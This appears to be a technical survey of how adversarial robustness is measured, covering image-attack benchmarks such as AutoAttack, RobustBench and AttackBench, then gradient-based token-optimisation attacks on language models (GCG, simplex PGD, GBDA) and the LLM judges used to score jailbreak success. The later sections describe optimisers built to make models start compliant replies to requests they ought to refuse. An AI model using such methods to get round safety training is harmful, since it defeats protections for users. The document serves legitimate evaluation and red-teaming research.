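Robust accuracy is measured less precisely on fewer test images. A robust accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, 1.5 on 1,000 images and 7 on 50. Small subsets are still common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, tests its networks on 1,024 images.

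A network's accuracy under attack depends partly on which images are tested. In an example from the documentation of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust networks, the default PGD attack from the Foolbox library reduces a network's accuracy to 58% on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and two runs of Auto-PGD reduce it to 52%. A much stronger set of attacks leaves the same network with 59.53% accuracy on the full test set. This figure is higher because the 50 images happened to be difficult. Comparing attacks on the same images avoids this problem, but with only 50 images, the six-point gap between PGD and Auto-PGD amounts to three images.

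Studies also differ in whether they count surviving images as a share of the whole test set or of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) gives the number of correctly classified images for each robust network, such as 8,706 out of 10,000 for one CIFAR-10 network. If half of those 8,706 images survived an attack, the result would be 43.5% of the whole test set but 50% of the correctly classified images.

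Finally, training the same network twice gives slightly different results. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 50.45%, 0.46 points above the strongest published method of its kind, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four training runs. If each method had been trained only once and both varied this much between runs, a 0.46-point lead would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

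### What "PGD-20" leaves open

Many results tables have a column headed "PGD-20", meaning PGD with 20 iterations. The label leaves out the norm, budget, loss, step size, starting point, number of restarts, code and test images. It determines the number of queries only if the attack runs once.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), PGD-20 takes steps of ε/10, so a pixel can need all 20 iterations to cross its allowed range, compared with eight at the common step size of ε/4. *Auto-ART* uses steps of about 2/255 by default, with 100 iterations. Durgule's 20-step attack had three restarts, so it could take 120 queries per image, compared with 40 for a single run.

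The 2026 study of activation amplification also shows how much the choice of attack matters on one network. These are its figures for a CIFAR-10 network with an earlier defence, at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 60.44% |
| PGD-20 | 52.70% |
| 30 steps with the Carlini and Wagner loss | 52.22% |
| PGD-100 | 51.07% |
| Worst result per image from all of the above | 49.73% |
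| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

A rival network with 50% accuracy under AutoAttack would be more robust than this one, but would look worse to a reader who compared that figure with this network's 52.70% under PGD-20. The fifth row also shows why it helps to combine attacks image by image. No single attack in the first four rows reduced accuracy below 51%, but they succeeded on different images.

### AutoAttack as a fixed yardstick

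Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would no longer have to choose the settings. It runs four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

| Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | 9, one for each of the likeliest wrong classes | 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | 9, for the same classes | 100 iterations |
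| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD adapts its step size, and FAB searches for the smallest perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the input closer to misclassification, so it can succeed where a defence has masked the model's gradients.

The attacks run one after another, and each gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail. If FAB takes three passes per iteration, the attacks use about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 queries on a robust image. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries in their L2 tests, presumably as an average over images, since images broken early need far fewer queries.

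Croce and Hein tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers. On 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the original figure was 0.03 points lower, but it came from 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which can take 72,000 queries per image.

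Some of the original figures came from subsets of the test images, so small differences are not very informative. The large ones usually came from defences on which at least one kind of attack failed badly:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
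| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The two adversarially trained networks are those of Mądry and colleagues. On k-winners-take-all, FAB broke no images, while the gradient-free Square Attack did best. Square Attack was also the strongest on MNIST, where it beat the original evaluation of all nine networks. The targeted version of Auto-PGD was the most dependable overall. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, whereas each of the other attacks was at least 59 points behind on some network.

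Croce and Hein modified AutoAttack for defences that use randomness. They averaged 20 gradients for each Auto-PGD step, used untargeted losses, dropped FAB and shortened Square Attack, so the name "AutoAttack" covers at least two different tests. The modified version still lowered all nine reported accuracies, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published networks and ranks them. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the L2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the figures reported in the papers.

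Three kinds of defence are not eligible, because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust:

- **Networks whose gradient is generally zero**, for example because they round their input. An attacker would need BPDA or another method suited to the particular defence.
- **Networks with any randomness.** Their answer to the same image can change between runs, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
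- **Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Backpropagating through that process is very difficult or takes too much computation.

Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable figures for some defences to inflated figures for all. They plan to relax the rules if someone finds a standard test that works for the excluded kinds of defence. Each entry also needs a public paper and, unless it is marked as unverified, a copy of the trained network.

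AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished, because such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. The warning came from experience with k-winners-take-all, where running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced the network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's figure next to the lowest figure that any attack has achieved.

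### Where the CIFAR-10 leaderboard stands

In April 2026, the L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench had 98 robust networks. The top one, a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without an attack. The best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had fallen to 36th, with 59.53% accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network was 79th, with 44.04%.

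The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may no longer reflect the best current networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published in July, found the same 98 networks and the same end date.

Bunzel also names a different network as the most robust, with 75.28%. That figure comes from AutoAttack. The network is in second place, and its best known figure is 73.10%. It is the top-ranked network plus MeanSparse, an operation inserted after training that makes the network's internal features sparser. The lower figure comes from Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, which works around MeanSparse when computing gradients.

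Three other entries on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards also add a component to a network that is listed separately, and a later attack lowered their AutoAttack figures too:

| Added component | Original network, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
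| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four additions seemed to improve robustness by one to five points under AutoAttack. Under the later attacks, all four modified networks were slightly less robust than the originals. The later attack on the network with the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, reused adversarial examples made for the original network. AutoAttack had issued a warning for the network with the ODE block but not for the three with MeanSparse.

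On ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack is much harder to beat. The developers of 11 CIFAR-10 entries had added the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues, which tries every wrong class. This lowered the measured robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 points.

### Overfitting to a fixed test

Even in good faith, researchers can easily design defences that pass a known, unchanging test. If they try many variants of a defence and keep the one that scores best under AutoAttack, they may select for networks on which AutoAttack fails. The dummy-class defence of Wang and colleagues, for example, did well under AutoAttack, but its robust accuracy fell by about half when Yu and colleagues attacked it with a loss function that matched its decision rule.

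An adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence, can find such weaknesses. But designing one takes time and skill, and the process can't be standardised because each attack is specific to its defence. Adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who broke several defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as a replacement for adaptive attacks. A defence that fails it is not robust, but one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. The RobustBench maintainers also treat AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

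Attacks can also overfit. Researchers have tested many new attacks mainly on two well-known adversarially trained defences. When Croce and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper, the best attack on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network led the next best by 0.03 points. Such a small lead on one network is weak evidence that an attack is better in general.

A different criticism is that AutoAttack's perturbations are unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the benchmark as a whole. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) summarises two objections, that the perturbations change images enough for a detector to spot them easily and that the results depend on image resolution. The first objection is about the threat that the budget represents. If a system includes a detector, the attacker's objective has to include fooling it. AutoAttack's objective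 doesn't, so this is another case for an adaptive attack.

### AttackBench: the same number of queries for every attack

RobustBench compares defences using one set of attacks, while AttackBench compares attacks using one set of networks. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, including one with no defence and the k-winners-take-all network, using all 10,000 test images. They then tested the more promising implementations on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images.

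A wrapper around each network counts the forward and backward passes for each image, with a limit of 2,000. After that, it returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code can keep running without crashing but gets no new information. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial perturbation found, so an attack that returns its last point instead of its best one isn't penalised. A digital fingerprint of each image lets later researchers check that they are using the same images.

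Minimum-norm attacks return a distance directly. For fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues search over ε. They start from a preset ε, such as 1 for L2, and double it after a failure or halve it after a success. Once they have one ε that fails and one that works, they bisect between them. The search has ten steps, so each run of the attack gets about 200 queries, or 100 iterations of Auto-PGD.

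### The optimality score

For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance found by any attack in the benchmark. Together these distances define an imaginary "best attack". Any attack's distances also give a curve of robust accuracy against ε, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. The optimality score compares an attack's area with that of the best attack:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A_best)

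Here ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack makes the network misclassify every image. A and A_best are the areas under the two curves from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0.

As an example, take five images and two attacks. The network already misclassifies the fifth image, so its distance is zero.

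| Image | Attack P | Attack Q | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best attack's curve starts at 80% and falls to 60% at ε = 0.2, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.6 and zero at 0.8. So ρ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.8 and ρε₀ = 0.64. The area under each curve is the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The areas are 0.40 for the best attack, 0.42 for P and 0.44 for Q. Subtracting each area from ρε₀ and dividing by the best attack's result gives P a score of 0.22/0.24 = 0.92 and Q a score of 0.20/0.24 = 0.83.

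P gets the higher score even though it did much worse on the fourth image. That image sets ε₀, so every attack gets the same value for it, including an attack that never breaks it. More generally, the score gives little weight to failures on the most robust images. Cinà and colleagues also report the share of images each attack breaks at any distance, which partly makes up for this.

The final score, called global optimality, is the average over all the networks for a dataset.

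### Which attacks scored highest

These are the top two attacks for each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD for L1 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
| L∞ | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2% |

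No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Auto-PGD did well although it is a fixed-budget attack and had to split its queries among ten perturbation budgets.

The basic iterative method from 2016 was close behind. Foolbox's version scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on ImageNet for L∞. Targeted Auto-PGD, from four years later, scored only about three points higher on CIFAR-10 and one point higher on ImageNet when given the same queries and a search over ε.

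Attacks with equal scores can also differ greatly in running time. In L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN took 278 seconds and Auto-PGD took 709, although Auto-PGD made fewer queries. The difference comes from the computation outside the queries and from how efficiently each library performs it.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient or take its sign, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Most also change the step size during the run, and no attack in first place used a fixed one. Adam and momentum appeared only occasionally. The attacks differ in many ways, and Cinà and colleagues did not add or remove one feature at a time, so these patterns don't isolate the effect of any one feature. But Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD directly with fixed-step PGD and also found that an adaptive step size worked better.

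### The same attack in different libraries

The largest differences in AttackBench were often between versions of the same attack. Auto-PGD for L1 scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the original code and 26% with the version in ART, another widely used library. ART's version makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one. The extra starts use up the queries at the first perturbation budgets, so the search ends before it reaches small budgets. The ART version still found adversarial examples for 98.8% of the images, but only with large perturbations.

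This result depends on the 2,000-query limit. An evaluator who tests one ε with no query limit would normally want more restarts, and ART's default could then find more adversarial examples. The low score is a warning about default settings and doesn't mean ART's code is wrong.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored only 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L∞, while the version in AdvLib, a library by Rony and Ben Ayed, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses DLR. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because the original code was among the best on CIFAR-10 with the same default. Running both versions with the same loss would show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

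Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately. This takes two backward passes instead of one, so these versions run fewer iterations for a fixed number of queries. The DeepFool attack in the TorchAttacks library and Foolbox's version of FMN for L0 could stop with an error during batch processing.

Preprocessing code can change a ranking too. RobustBench also ranks networks on images with natural corruptions such as fog. In May 2022, its maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing and cropping step from the ImageNet version of that test, and the top two networks swapped places.

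### What the scores leave out

AttackBench runs nearly every attack with its default settings, so a low score may reflect poor defaults rather than a poor algorithm. Carlini and Wagner's attack is an exception because its defaults need far more than 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues shortened both the attack and its search for the penalty weight, so its scores are for a much shorter attack than the one Carlini and Wagner designed.

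The scores also cover only images, untargeted attacks and nine networks. Attacks on malware detectors or other systems might rank differently.

The best attack is only an estimate. If every attack misses the same nearby adversarial example, the best attack misses it too, and all the scores come out too high. This matters most for L0, where Cinà and colleagues had only six implementations to compare, against 42 for L2. With so few implementations, σ-zero's own results largely set the standard it is judged by, so its 98.4% is less impressive than the same score would be for L2.

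Scionis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AttackBench, used the same score to build sets of attacks. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per extra query. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries, because longer runs rarely improve their results.

They tested these sets on 13 defences they hadn't used to build them. For L2, a set limited to 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. For L1, the count rose from eight with 4,000 queries to all 13 with 12,000. For L∞, the norm most studies focus on, the count reached ten, and AutoAttack was still better on the other three.

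They also found that RobustBench rankings depend heavily on ε. When they changed the budget from the standard one, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places for L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two for L∞. They therefore rank defences by how close each one's whole curve of robust accuracy against ε comes to the highest robust accuracy that any tested defence achieves at each budget. This avoids choosing one ε, but it requires deciding how much weight to give small and large budgets. Someone who cares about a particular budget still needs the curve.

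### A reporting checklist

A study that reports robust accuracy should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack and get the same number:

- **Network.** Release the trained weights and the preprocessing code. Give the results of several training runs, or state that there was only one.
- **Images.** Identify the test images, by index or fingerprint if they are a subset. State whether percentages refer to all of them or only to those classified correctly before the attack.
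- **Constraint.** Give the norm, ε and the scale of the pixel values. For L1 and L2, describe how the attack combines the projection with the box constraint.
- **Objective.** Name the loss, state whether the attack is targeted, and explain how it chooses its targets.
- **Optimiser.** Give the starting point, step size, any schedule or momentum, the number of iterations and the number of restarts. State whether the code returns the best point or the last.
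- **Cost.** Count forward and backward passes per image, including restarts and any search over ε or a penalty weight.
- **Code.** Name the library and version, and list every default that differs from the original attack.
- **Results.** Report accuracy without an attack, under each attack and under the worst attack for each image. Add a curve over several budgets, or publish the distance for every image.
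- **Checks.** Confirm that an attack with no limit on the perturbation breaks every image, that more iterations barely change the result, and that attacks without gradients don't do better than attacks with them.
- **Adaptive attack.** Describe the attack designed for this particular defence, which parts of the defence it targets, and what the authors tried that didn't work.

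## Text inputs: gradient methods on discrete symbols

Image attacks can change each pixel slightly, which is impossible with text. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries, so an attacker can only replace one token with another.

The model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking up a row in a table. This lookup has no derivative, but it can be replaced by a multiplication that has one. *ADAPT* (2026), which optimises prompts to study what a model's internal features respond to, describes this standard technique. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's entry and 0 everywhere else, gives the same row. Backpropagation then gives a gradient g with one entry per vocabulary token at every position in the text.

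### What goes wrong

Replacing one token with another changes two entries of the one-hot vector by 1, so the change always has an L2 norm of √2. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) therefore limited the number of changes, an L0 budget. Their attack on a news-topic classifier changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People still understood the altered texts, and their median accuracy at classifying them fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

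Replacing whole words is harder, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements likely to preserve the meaning, they found adversarial examples with one or two swaps for 2% of the correctly classified reviews.

The gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of a swap. Suppose the attacker wants to lower a loss. The first-order estimate of the change from replacing token a with token b is g_b − g_a. Take a vocabulary of three tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3, and a loss of (u − 1)², where u is the embedding. The text currently contains the first token, where the slope of the loss is −2:

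| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second token | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Third token | 3 | −6 | +3 |

The estimate favours the third token, which makes things worse. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that this can happen because a first-order approximation is most accurate close to the current point, and other tokens may be far away.

If mixtures of tokens are allowed, the best solution may not correspond to any text. Mixing two-thirds of the first token with one-third of the third gives an embedding of 1 and a loss of zero, but rounding this mixture to the token with the larger share gives back the original text.

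### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, allow mixtures of tokens during the search and round them to real tokens afterwards. Each position has one weight per vocabulary token. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a point in the probability simplex, whose corners are the real tokens. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings.

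A gradient step usually leaves the simplex, so the attack projects the result s back onto it:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0), with ψ chosen so that the pᵢ add up to 1

The sorting method for the L1 ball also finds ψ, with the entries of s in place of the absolute changes and 1 in place of ε.

For example, take three tokens with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), a gradient of (−4, 0, 2) and a step size of 0.1. The step gives (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), whose entries sum to 1.2. The quotients are (0.9 − 1)/1 = −0.1, (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2 and (1.2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.067. The second entry exceeds its quotient and the third doesn't, so ψ = 0.2 and the projection is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

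The projection sets many weights to exactly zero. In one run on the open model Falcon 7B Instruct, it reduced the candidate tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

A second projection moves the weights closer to a corner, to reduce the error from rounding. It uses the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ², as a measure of how spread out the weights are. The index is zero when one token has all the weight, and 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the target is 0.32, the projection moves the two nonzero weights away from their average until they reach (0.8, 0.2, 0).

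After each iteration, the attack rounds every position to the token with the largest weight and recomputes the loss on the resulting text. It returns the best text from the whole run. Geisler and colleagues found that good mixtures were much easier to find than good texts, and that many iterations could pass without an improvement in the rounded text.

The second projection may not matter much. The average loss on one model was 0.078 with both the projection and a method for varying the length of the text, and 0.092 with neither. The standard errors were 0.009 and 0.014, so the difference could be due to chance.

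GBDA, an earlier attack, keeps the weights on the simplex in another way, by computing them with a softmax so that they always add up to 1. Softmax has the same drawback as the tanh change of variables for pixels, because its slope vanishes near the corners. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the starting point gives the original token a weight of 0.99994. At that point, the slope of the weight with respect to its own logit is only about 0.00006.

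*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) instead multiplies each weight by exp(−ηgᵢ), where η is the step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, the example's weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) become about (0.6, 0.4, 0). A weight of zero stays zero under this rule, so the search has to start with every weight positive.

### Ranking swaps and testing them

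The other main approach keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, there are about 1.3 million possible single swaps. Testing each one would take a separate forward pass, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate every swap's effect on the loss.

The HotFlip attack relies on these estimates and uses a beam search to combine several swaps, keeping a few promising sequences of changes at each stage. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position, then computes the true loss for a random sample of these swaps and keeps the best. In the three-token example, if the second and third tokens were both on the shortlist, GCG would reject the third after one forward pass and choose the second.

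GCG uses forward passes to make its final choice of token, so the gradient doesn't have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaced GCG's gradient with a predicted one and got comparable success rates, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Perturbing the embeddings

An attacker who can feed embeddings directly into the model doesn't need tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding at each position, limits its norm to ε, and updates it using the sign of the gradient. This is ordinary PGD without a box constraint. But the perturbed embeddings generally don't match any token, so they can't be entered as text.

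Embedding attacks are still useful for training, where a discrete search for every example would take too long. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous and discrete attacks in training. How well resistance to one carries over to the other has to be tested. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98.16% of texts against their ordinary classifier, 87.43% after training with perturbed embeddings and 69.32% after training with real character changes. The last classifier had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of change that the attack used.

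### Comparisons at equal computing cost

The compute needed for a query depends on the model's size and the text's length, so query counts are a poor way to compare these attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which don't depend on the hardware. For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token and a backward pass about 4N.

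*Claudini* (2026) includes a test of 33 published methods on open models. Each method had 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find a 15-token input that makes the model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets leave little room for tricks that depend on the meaning of the text. These are average losses for four of the methods, where lower is better:

| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | PGD on the simplex | GBDA | PEZ |
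|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.88 | 7.08 | 3.66 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 6.04 | 13.36 | 17.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.54 | 12.15 | 10.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 3.64 | 11.31 | 12.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 7.12 | 11.17 | 11.98 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 4.44 | 11.01 | 11.21 |

PEZ optimises embeddings and moves them to the nearest real tokens at each step. Giving every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 the same probability would produce a loss of 11.5, so GBDA and PEZ mostly achieved very little.

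PGD on the simplex and GCG tied on average, although Geisler and colleagues had reported that PGD was up to ten times as fast. Their comparison measured time, and they ran PGD on 25 prompts at once. Tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss by 1.17, far more than the difference between the two methods. The tuning used only Qwen and didn't always help on other models. For ADC, another relaxation method, tuning lowered the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89.

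Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, compared 14 optimisers on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. The task was to make a model likely to begin a compliant reply to a request it should refuse. Each optimiser had 45 runs per model, from 15 requests and three random seeds, with at most 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run. They ranked the optimisers by the lowest loss each reached in a run, then averaged the ranks. A difference of 1.48 in average rank was statistically significant.

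PAL, a variant of GCG that tests 128 swaps per step instead of 512, did best, with an average rank of about 3. MAC, which adds momentum to GCG, averaged about 3.5, and GCG about 4.5. Only PAL was significantly better than GCG. GBDA and PEZ again did poorly, but the study did not include PGD on the simplex.

HotFlip, which follows the gradient without testing its choices, came last by a significant margin. A version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers averaged about 5, statistically level with GCG. Testing swaps therefore seems to matter more than ranking them well, although the gradient still helps, since PAL did significantly better than its random version. (The random version also tested fewer swaps per step, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference.)

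The ranking at a third of the computing budget was almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98. At a thirtieth of the budget, the correlation was only 0.58, partly because the beam-search methods make fast progress early and then stall. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search. The order was similar, with a correlation of 0.94, but PAL's lead over GCG was no longer significant.

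### The same comparability problems, and a new one

Unequal budgets are as much a problem for text as for images. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the computation per optimisation step for five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found a 16-fold range. One GCG step took as much computation as generating about 87 responses of 256 tokens, so a study that counts only steps, or only responses, can heavily favour one kind of attack.

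Running time is also a poor basis for comparing methods, because it can vary widely between implementations of the same method. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG with the same settings for 500 steps. The average final losses were close, at 0.597 and 0.633, but one implementation took about 60 minutes and the other 149.

Implementation differences can also change the success rate. A search over tokens can end at a sequence that no typed text produces, because the tokeniser would split the same characters differently. Earlier software checked only the part of the text that the attack had changed, so it missed tokens that merge with their neighbours. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) checks the whole conversation and found additional impossible sequences in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs. This check and other tokenisation fixes raised the measured success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the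 same algorithm, weights and data.

Text attacks also have no standard perturbation budget. *AdversariaLLM* points out that an attacker can usually write almost anything, so a limit on the distance from some original text means little. The length of the text the attacker controls matters instead, and it varies between studies.

Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is harder with open-ended text than with images. Anyone can check whether an image was misclassified, so a weak attack can only make a model look too robust. For text, success may mean a low loss, a response that matches some pattern, or a verdict from another language model acting as a judge. A judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes, so measured robustness is no longer an upper bound on true robustness. *AdversariaLLM*'s companion package includes 13 judges, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*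 (2025) found that judges' resistance to manipulation depends strongly on the model used and the wording of its instructions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labellers, using 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had classified as harmful. The labellers agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced subset, four other judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more than half the time. The selection had already removed the obvious refusals, which made the test hard, so the judges would probably do better on a typical set of responses.

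False positives most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses as harmful, an attack that generates 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's errors.

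Ben-Tov and Sharif avoid most of this by ranking optimisers on loss. They also report a correlation of 0.90 between this ranking and one based on judged success, but their judge was a version of StrongREJECT. Human labels for a sample of responses from each optimiser would be a stronger check.
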